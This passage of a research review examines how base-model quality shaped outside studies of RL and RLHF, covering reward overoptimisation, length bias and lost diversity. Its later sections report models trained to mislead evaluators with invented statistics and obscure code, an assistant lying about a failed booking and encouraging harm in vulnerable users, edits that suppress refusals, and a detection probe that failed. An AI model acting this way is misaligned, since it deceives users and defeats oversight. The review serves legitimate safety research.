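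Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model specialised in mathematics, on only 8,000 problems. The model learned to write long chains of reasoning and to reconsider its own steps. Most early reproductions used some version of Qwen2.5, whose base models could already follow instructions and reflect on their answers before any reinforcement learning. This may have made the method look easier than it is. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied the method to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, and found that they changed in different ways during training.

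In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) examined why two base models of the same size can respond so differently to the same training. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both did badly at first. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

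The smallest Qwen2.5 base model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, fails to learn to reason on Countdown with the same training code, probably because it almost never reaches a correct answer by chance. Size matters within the Qwen family, but it can't explain the gap between Qwen and Llama.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for habits that might explain it, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. The Qwen base model did both more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and also more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over twenty times as many parameters.

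To test whether the habits caused the difference, they fine-tuned the small Llama model on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed these habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong final answers worked just as well. With solutions whose reasoning was left blank or replaced by filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%. This rules out the explanation that Llama only needed practice with the format or more room to write.

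They also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text. A larger Qwen model had selected the text for these habits and rewritten it as questions, reasoning and answers. Llama again caught up with Qwen. A control set of the same size, with few of the habits, helped little.

Training a model of this size on 8.3 million tokens takes around 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, or about five minutes on one H100 at the efficiency assumed for Pythia earlier. Repairing an apparently serious defect in a base model therefore took very little compute, once somebody knew what was missing and had a stronger model to write the examples. This is evidence against the view that outsiders must wait for a better base model, but it comes from one puzzle and one pair of models. Qwen may also be an unusual model to compare against, since its mathematics scores have improved even with random rewards.

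### Separating size, tokens and data mix

Most of these comparisons change more than one property of the base model.

| Comparison | Size | Pretraining tokens | Data mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B, Huang and colleagues | Differs | Same | Same |
| GPT-2 and LLaMA, Gudibande and colleagues | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| OPT, Pythia, LLaMA and Llama 2, Wang and colleagues | Same | Differs | Differs |
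| Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, Gandhi and colleagues | Same | Differs | Differs |
| Llama-3.2-3B with two sets of extra text, Gandhi and colleagues | Same | Same | Differs |

Researchers who pretrain their own models can run better versions of this experiment. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them from mathematical text, and saved snapshots during training. They then ran reinforcement learning from each snapshot, rewarding answers that passed automatic checks.

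Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18% in a base model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens. But the 18% comes from the random seeds that worked, and between 4 and 10 billion tokens some seeds failed to improve at all. Huang and colleagues' 1B runs also split by seed. In both cases the base model may have been close enough to the threshold for luck to decide the outcome, so a single run on a weak base model can be very misleading.

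Competition mathematics was harder, so Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. They pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens. It performed better than the 1B model both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. They also trained the 1B model on an additional 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning, and its gain was much larger.

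The larger model took four times as much pretraining compute as the original, while adding the extra text took only 20% more. The extra text changed both the amount and the mix of the training data, but 20% more text of the same kind would probably not have had such an effect. Generating more answers per problem during reinforcement learning didn't change the final result, so a group with a weak base model could not make up for it that way.

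Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, separated size from tokens more systematically by using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for solving puzzles. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and fitted the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt with

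R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it was not trained on. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference value of 10^20 FLOP. The first term is the result when C equals C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

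Loss was a very good predictor of how many puzzles a model solved. When Shen and colleagues ranked the models by each measure, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 at the lowest amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at the highest, so more reinforcement learning did not let the weaker models catch up. The gain from extra reinforcement learning depended mostly on the number of pretraining tokens and less on the number of parameters.

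This supports defining base-model quality by how well a model predicts text, with size as only one contributor. It is less clear that the overall loss of a general language model would predict as much, because pretraining and puzzles in the chess experiment came from the same narrow subject. A general model can become better at predicting web pages without becoming better at arithmetic. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens, but most of its pretraining text was mathematical and they tested it on mathematics.

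The chess results also show gradual improvement instead of a sharp threshold. This is consistent with the theory because the score is an average over many puzzles. If each puzzle has its own threshold, a slightly better base model will cross a few more thresholds, and the average will rise smoothly. The models rarely solved the hardest group of puzzles, so Shen and colleagues left it out of the average.

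An outside group usually has to choose among finished base models. Bansal and colleagues found that the more often a base model solved a problem at least once in several attempts, the better it generally did after reinforcement learning. A researcher could test for this with little compute by sampling a few dozen answers per problem from each candidate before choosing one to train. For safety research, the equivalent would be to check how often each candidate already shows the behaviour under study.

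## Safety findings from feedback training on open models

Reward overoptimisation is one of the safety problems that turn up in almost any base model. It is hard to study because raters are expensive. To find out when true quality starts to fall, researchers need judgements of fresh answers at many points during training, and many judgements at each point because the differences are small.

### A reward model in place of people

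In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by using a model in place of human labellers. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. On those labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and used each proxy to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The proxy's score corresponds to what a company can monitor during a real training run, while the gold score stands in for what people would think of the answers.

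As PPO went on, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose own score counts as zero. α and β are constants fitted to the results (this β is not the size of the KL penalty, which was zero in most of the runs).

The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and equals β times d there. On this curve, the policy has lost its entire gain at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the distance at the peak. The KL divergence is then e², or about 7.4, times what it was at the peak.

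If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a divergence of 20. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models had a smaller β while α hardly changed, so a somewhat better reward model allows much more training before quality falls.

The same problem affects best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score, without training the policy. The formula d(α − βd) fit best there. Gao and colleagues chose it from results with n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results with n up to 60,000.

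Policy size mattered little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two scores was nearly the same. The policy and the reward model were both small in the two Pythia-1B runs that collapsed, and this result suggests the reward model was more likely the cause, although Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

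A base model weaker than GPT-3 would have been enough for this experiment. The largest model used was about the size of GPT-J, and the only proxy reward models too weak to use had fewer than 3 million parameters. However, outside researchers did not have OpenAI's gold reward model.

### Simulated annotators

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues simulated human raters by prompting commercial language models to choose the better of two answers. They made 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the prompt's wording and its examples, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A thousand comparisons cost $6, versus about $300 with crowdworkers.

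Dubois and colleagues checked their simulated annotators against people. Before the random flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth crowdworker. The team also spent $3,000 on real comparisons for 10,000 instructions and trained LLaMA-7B by the same methods on both the human and the simulated labels. People and simulated annotators ranked 11 systems almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 when ChatGPT and the other systems trained outside the team were excluded.

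The most informative check tested for overoptimisation. With human labels, the models' win rates rose and then fell as training went on, and the 13 simulated annotators reproduced this pattern. With labels from GPT-4 using a single prompt, win rates kept rising, even though those labels agreed with people as often as the simulated annotators' did. A researcher who relied on that one prompt would have greatly overestimated how long it is safe to train.

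Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistency is part of the explanation. People disagree with each other and with themselves, which makes for a worse reward model, and the single GPT-4 prompt was far more consistent. Inconsistency can't be the full explanation, because the gold model in OpenAI's experiment was perfectly consistent and the policies still overoptimised. But in that experiment the proxies were smaller than the gold model and most runs had no KL penalty, so there were other reasons for training to go wrong.

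Training with PPO on feedback from the realistic simulator, which used 13 noisy annotators, did not improve the model. Human raters preferred the PPO model's answers to text-davinci-003's 55% of the time when it was trained on human feedback, 50% with feedback from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 43% with feedback from the 13 noisy annotators. The model before PPO scored 44%. Most of the training methods took less than two hours on eight A100s.

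### Ensembles of small reward models

AlpacaFarm's materials and Pythia let university researchers repeat OpenAI's experiment and test a remedy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Their gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, and they flipped 25% of its labels in half of the experiments.

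The remedy was to train five proxies instead of one and score answers cautiously when the proxies' scores differ. Suppose one proxy has a flaw and gives a garbled answer a score of 3, while the others give it 0, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.64, which is higher than the score of a decent answer that all five proxies rate at 0.5. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, so the garbled answer gets −0.1 and the decent answer still gets 0.5. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the garbled answer gets about −0.06, and the decent answer stays at 0.5 because its scores don't vary.

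For best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods prevented overoptimisation, but plain averaging did not when the labels were noisy. PPO needed a small KL penalty (0.01) as well as the ensemble to prevent it. With a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance.

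Their largest best-of-n test, with 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, took about 700 A100-hours, which would cost $1,000 to $2,100 at the rental prices used earlier. The remedy only requires fine-tuning several copies of the base model a group already has, so it suits groups that can't get a better one.

The ensemble may work less well with human raters. Its five proxy reward models began from the same Pythia model and learned from the same labels, differing only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. An ensemble can average out random label flips, but if raters share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, all five proxies will learn it and there will be no disagreement to act on.

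Pythia was not strictly necessary for this finding, because *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in the gold score using only OPT models. The policy and the proxy had 1.3 billion parameters each, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Meta had released OPT five months before OpenAI's paper came out, so outsiders already had good enough base models when they first read about the method.

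### Overoptimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also suffers from overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

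As the penalty got weaker and the models moved further from their starting points, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. OpenAI's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the formula's exact form may not mean much here.

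Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a training objective that constrains the model too little. A model can lower the loss on a pair of answers while making a third answer, one that appeared in no comparison, much more probable.

Under the same penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its starting point than the larger models and began to deteriorate almost immediately. OpenAI found that policy size matters little, but the two results are compatible because in DPO the same network acts as both policy and reward model. The smaller models also relied more on length to judge which answer was better. A group with only the smallest Pythia model would have discovered the effect but overestimated how strong it was.

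Training the 63 combinations of method, penalty and model size would take about 14 hours on eight H100s, based on the earlier estimate for DPO, which assumes efficient training.

### What simulated feedback can't show

A gold model provides a true score for every answer at almost no cost, so it is useful for studying how a proxy departs from what it was trained to imitate. Researchers can't use it to study how human ratings depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and cite an old example in which a robot hand learning from human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball. The raters judged what they could see, so a reward model that copied them perfectly would have made the same mistake.

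They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold for models that can. AlpacaFarm is limited by its need for annotators much stronger than the model in training. A university can rent access to a stronger model, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. AlpacaFarm's human checks used fairly simple requests without follow-ups, and both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers.

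### Longer answers

That preference can account for much of what RLHF seems to achieve. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran PPO on LLaMA-7B with LoRA, using three public preference datasets: one labelled by human raters, one labelled from votes on a technical question-and-answer site, and one synthetic.

To separate length from quality, "A Long Way to Go" sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On the human-labelled dataset, only 2% of the total gain came from within the groups. The rest came from answers getting longer, from 100 tokens to 230 on average. The within-group share was 27% on the synthetic data and 53% on the technical questions, where the answers were already close to the maximum length.

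They then threw away the reward model and rewarded length alone, with

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

where L is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5.

| Preference data | Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| General questions, human labels | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, votes | 58% | 59% |
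| Conversations, synthetic labels | 63% | 64% |

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators judged these comparisons, but their preference for longer answers does not seem to explain the result. Sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest produced longer text than the length-only reward did on the human-labelled dataset (141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty helps because it penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point. Padding an answer with repetition moves it far, so adding detail is the least penalized way to write more.

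The datasets favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models amplified this preference. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the human-labelled data by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little beyond a preference for longer answers.

A weaker base model would probably have shown the same effect, since any model can write longer answers. It might have exaggerated the effect, because smaller Pythia models relied more on length when trained with DPO. For the same reason, the 2% figure may describe 7-billion-parameter reward models from 2023 better than it describes RLHF in general.

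### Better generalisation and less variety

Safety depends partly on whether behaviour learned in training holds up on different kinds of requests. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons to train LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. For general instructions, they reused the LLaMA-7B models that AlpacaFarm had released and included harder multi-step requests among the tests. Part of the work took place at Meta.

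With GPT-4 as judge, the RLHF models beat the supervised ones on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and their advantage grew as the test inputs moved further from the training data. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) have since proved that if the reward is a linear function of known features and the training data cover those features well, the generalisation error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Bounds of this type usually concern new examples from the same source as the training data, so the proof gives little support for the finding about unfamiliar inputs.

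RLHF also made the models more repetitive. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the answers differed in wording, meaning and logical content. The RLHF models' answers varied much less than those of the supervised models. On some measures, even their answers to different prompts were more alike. This is a problem for safety testers who use one model to generate attacks on another, because they need many different attacks. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity, so RLHF does not account for all of the diversity lost in a finished chatbot.

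Kirk and colleagues also trained OPT models of five sizes. These did worse overall, but a group without LLaMA could have used them to study how diversity changes with training and size.

### Wrong answers that convince people

None of these experiments shows that a model trained with RLHF can fool a careful human. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 7-billion-parameter open models and 150 hours of human evaluation. The two lead researchers were at Tsinghua University and Berkeley, and three of the nine authors worked at Anthropic.

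In one task, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team ran PPO against a reward model trained on human evaluations of such arguments, and separately against one trained on general chatbot preferences. In the other task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs and was rewarded for each one that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward imitated the quick checks human evaluators had made in a pilot. Hired evaluators then had three minutes to judge each argument or ten to judge each program.

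The training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more of the output. The table shows the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

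The trained model was better at inventing evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator thought to write. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the flawed code with a probe, a small classifier run on a model's internal activations. This kind of probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

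These results have not held up well. While trying to build on the reading experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that their trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. They traced this to code that cut each story to a few hundred tokens, although the average story was about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't assess correctness, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

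Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. PPO then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had fallen slightly in the original set-up. When they restored the original information gap but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Each run took about three days on eight A100s, and they had the resources for only one at a time.

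*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from members of the original team, who say that many developers shorten their training texts and that they hid the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to read long documents. This is true of some rating work, but the team's own evaluators had the passage, and a company that trained a model to answer questions about missing text would normally treat the omission as a bug.

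The finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still holds, though nobody has repeated that measurement with the corrected code. The evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this is now weaker. The programming result is more reliable, since the cuts affected only about a third of the problems, but a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators.

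Llama 2's context limit was part of the problem. The model can process at most 4,096 tokens, fewer than the average story contained, whereas Llama 3.1 can process 128,000. But the team cut the stories much shorter than Llama 2's limit required.

### Models trained on user approval

Companies can also train models on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta assistant that had already been through safety training, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Most of the team came from universities and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

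The assistant talked to simulated users, who rated its answers. In most of the experiments, another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, then trained the assistant on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and the cycle repeated.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the assistant learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted encouragement.

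Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, giving them backgrounds that hinted they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to recognise those users and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The obvious defences were unreliable. Mixing in safety data, even up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant talked users out of booking instead. Harmful behaviour also tended to carry over to other scenarios,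 sometimes quite different ones.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how common such users are in reality. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a tiny minority was enough to produce the effect. Chandna and colleagues, who are sceptical of the reading experiment, write that optimising for user feedback has since led production systems to mislead people, which lends the argument some support. However, Carroll worked on both papers, so this is not an independent endorsement.

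A much weaker model would probably not have been enough, because the assistant had to pick up hints about a person's character and write advice to match. In one of the four scenarios, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was not realistic enough even to play the simulated users, so the team used GPT-4o-mini there. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters.

By 2026, PPO on models of this size was routine enough to be one step in a study of another question. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five open assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters to suppress refusals of harmful requests, then tested whether further training would restore them. The edit cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. PPO raised it only to 7%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 61%. The two kinds of training used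 different data, so the gap doesn't show that one method is safer. PPO may have had little effect because the edited models rarely refused, which would have left few refusals to reward.

### Which base models the studies needed

| Study | Models trained | Source of feedback | Would a weaker base have served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 series, 1.2B and 6B | Gold reward model | Yes |
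| Coste and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | Gold reward model | It was already weak |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | Human comparisons | They were already weak |
| Singhal and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | People, votes and synthetic labels | Probably |
| Kirk and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, some OPT | Human comparisons | For part of the work |
| Dubois and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Simulated annotators and crowdworkers | Probably not |
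| Wen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Reward models, simple program tests | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma 2 | Simulated users | Probably not |

Weak base models were enough to study how training exploits a reward model, and mostly enough to study how it affects the length and variety of outputs. But several of these experiments also relied on a stronger model. The Pythia ensemble experiments used a gold reward model that AlpacaFarm had built on LLaMA-7B, and the DPO experiments used GPT-4 to judge summaries. A stronger model was convenient but not always necessary, since the OPT experiment used a larger model from the same weak family as its gold model.

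AlpacaFarm is harder to classify. Its simulated annotators would work with any policy, but the team wanted to rank methods by comparing their outputs on general instructions with those of text-davinci-003. Assistants built on OPT or Pythia lost to that model too often for the comparison to show reliably which method was best.

The studies of deception and manipulation needed LLaMA-class models or better. The failed replication suggests that testing whether training favours misleading people over helping them also requires a model that could earn its reward by being right. If the base model can't do the task, or can't read enough of the text to try, training can only make it more persuasive, and the experiment will make RLHF look more dangerous than it is.

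## Other candidate bottlenecks: data, know-how, evaluation and access

The safety studies on open models also relied on published preference comparisons, working PPO code and GPT-4 as a judge. Any of these could have been the bottleneck for outside researchers. One way to find out is to check when each became available and whether experiments followed.

### The long wait for an open reproduction

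OpenAI's summarisation study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), is a good test because OpenAI published so much of it. The study used models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. In September 2020 OpenAI released the human comparisons, a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model and the code to run it.

By then, outsiders already had the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, a base model that had been public since 2019 and was larger than the smaller of the two. The smaller model was also worth reproducing, because raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

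| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | OpenAI publishes its comparisons and a trained 1.3B model |
| June 2021 | EleutherAI publishes GPT-J (6B) |
| October 2022 | CarperAI publishes the trlX library |
| January 2023 | A tutorial runs all three steps of RLHF on GPT-J |
| April 2023 | EleutherAI publishes Pythia |
| December 2023 | The trlX team reports human judgements of its models' summaries |
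| March 2024 | An open reproduction shows results improving with model size |

The length of the wait depends on what counts as a reproduction. Huang and colleagues, who published in March 2024, claim only the first open reproduction of how results improve with model size. In December 2023, Havrilla and colleagues described their work as the first known open-source replications of several RLHF models. The January 2023 tutorial came before both, but nobody had judged its summaries. A working run came 19 months after GPT-J's release, one with human judgements after 30 months, and one with several model sizes and random seeds after 33.

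The base models of the time may still have been too weak, since models of equal size can differ in quality. This is plausible for GPT-2, which was trained on far less text than the GPT-3 models OpenAI used, but less plausible for GPT-J. Havrilla and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 20 billion parameters on Anthropic's conversations, and the one based on GPT-J was the most accurate, at 72%. Their best reward model for summaries also used GPT-J, so a base model from June 2021 was still the best of those they tried in 2023. Pythia, which Huang and colleagues used, was no better than the OPT models of 2022.

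Base-model quality therefore explains little of the wait for summarisation after June 2021. Hardware probably explains some of it. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, or 40 days on eight GPUs, and acknowledged that not all researchers had that much computing power. By the more cautious estimate given earlier, a similar run on Pythia takes 3.3 days on eight newer GPUs.

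Some groups are still short of hardware. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, citing limited computing resources, although much better base models were free to download by then.

### Small details that decide whether PPO works

Huang and colleagues give three reasons why RLHF was hard to reproduce: subtle implementation details, the difficulty of evaluating general assistants, and slow training. They chose summarization as their task because short texts are quick to generate and easy to judge.

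Part of the know-how was unpublished. The code repository for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) is for running the finished models. OpenAI had published training code for its 2019 project, but that code used an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. Huang and colleagues first reproduced the 2019 project, in October 2023. When they moved on to reproducing the summarization work, they had to guess at some steps by studying OpenAI's code and the behaviour of its released model.

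One of their details concerns the marker that tells a model where a text ends. Texts in a training batch must have equal length, so the program adds padding to the shorter ones, and the training loss ignores the padding. A common shortcut is to use the end marker as padding. The loss then ignores the real end marker too, and the model doesn't learn to stop. The Weights & Biases tutorial used this shortcut in its reward-model code, where it probably did less harm because a reward model doesn't generate text.

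The end marker also determines where to read the reward model's score. A reward model produces a number at every token, but its training uses only the number at the end marker, so an answer without an end marker has no valid score. The other numbers are meaningless and almost always negative. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the number is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end marker.

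Huang and colleagues suspect OpenAI solved this by always generating the same number of tokens and cutting each answer off at the first end marker. Any answer without a marker got a fixed score of −1. This gives every answer a score and discourages long ones.

Giving unfinished answers a score of −1 penalises them only if ordinary summaries score higher. But the scores have no natural zero, so they might centre on 3 after one training run and on −5 after another. In the second case, an answer that never ended would score higher than a decent summary, and PPO would train the model to ramble. Normalising the rewards so that human-written summaries average zero prevents this, because an unfinished answer then always scores one point below that average.

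Other teams normalised rewards differently. The GPT-J tutorial subtracted the score of the human summary of the same post. Havrilla and colleagues divided rewards by their running standard deviation and found that this worked notably better without subtracting the mean. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) of the Russian company SaluteDevices rescaled scores by a moving average and a moving standard deviation, but their runs still often diverged suddenly.

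They had more success with normalising the advantages in each batch. In PPO, an advantage measures how much better a choice turned out than the value model had predicted, and normalising gives

A′ = (A − mean of the batch) / (standard deviation of the batch)

This keeps the size of the updates roughly constant, but it causes trouble once the model stops improving. Advantages of 0.02 and −0.02, which may be pure noise, become 1 and −1, just as advantages of 2 and −2 do. The updates stay just as large but no longer help, and the model slowly deteriorates. Kutalev and Markoff had to stop training early or lower the learning rate.

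*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), by a team from Fudan University and ByteDance, describes how such problems affected the field in July 2023. The team writes that researchers quickly took up supervised fine-tuning after LLaMA arrived, but the cost of trial and error discouraged them from going on to RLHF, because PPO often failed repeatedly. Reward was a poor indicator of these failures, so the team recommends watching perplexity, answer length and KL divergence instead. The team's version of PPO, tested on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, combines several known fixes, the most important of which limit how far training can change the model.

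If they are right, a better base model removed one obstacle, and researchers then ran into the next. Zheng and colleagues were introducing a more stable version of PPO, so they had a reason to emphasise instability. But Kutalev and Markoff, and Havrilla and colleagues, report much the same difficulties.

### Libraries and ways around PPO

Libraries let researchers reuse other people's fixes instead of rediscovering them. A user runs PPO with trlX by naming a base model and supplying a function that scores text. The tutorial's first example, which trains GPT-2 to write positive text, needs only a few lines of code. Havrilla and colleagues also published settings that worked for them, such as batches of at least 128 examples and a learning rate about a tenth of that used for supervised fine-tuning. They added ways to reduce memory use so that some models fit on a single consumer graphics card.

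The library's users still had to write the reward normalisation step themselves, and the GPT-J tutorial warns about both that step and the KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reward model's loss is simple to program, and that most of the difficulty is in loading the data correctly and spreading the training over many machines. Many more tools for this have appeared since. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites trlX and OpenRLHF, which later overtook it in popularity, alongside systems for asynchronous training, mixed hardware and low-precision arithmetic.

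Researchers could also avoid PPO, and most of the details above, by using DPO, which came out in May 2023. *From r to Q* (2024) used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on OpenAI's summary comparisons. The supervised fine-tuning ran on four mid-range data-centre GPUs, and the DPO settings came from the original DPO paper.

Havrilla and colleagues tested another method of this kind, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). It assigns a reward of 1 to each preferred answer in the data and −1 to each rejected one, then learns from those fixed answers. In conversations, raters preferred the ILQL models to the supervised ones at least 60% of the time at every size. ILQL also exploited flaws in the reward less than PPO did and needed much less compute.

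It is hard to credit LLaMA with all the feedback training that followed it, because DPO arrived three months later and made the most difficult part of the process optional. A researcher who started in late 2023 had a better base model and needed far less expertise than one who started a year earlier.

### Preference data

OpenAI's experience shows why outsiders might have expected data to be the main obstacle. In its 2019 project, raters often gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were mediocre. For the 2020 study, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room and in video calls. Few university groups could have organised this. The contractors then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

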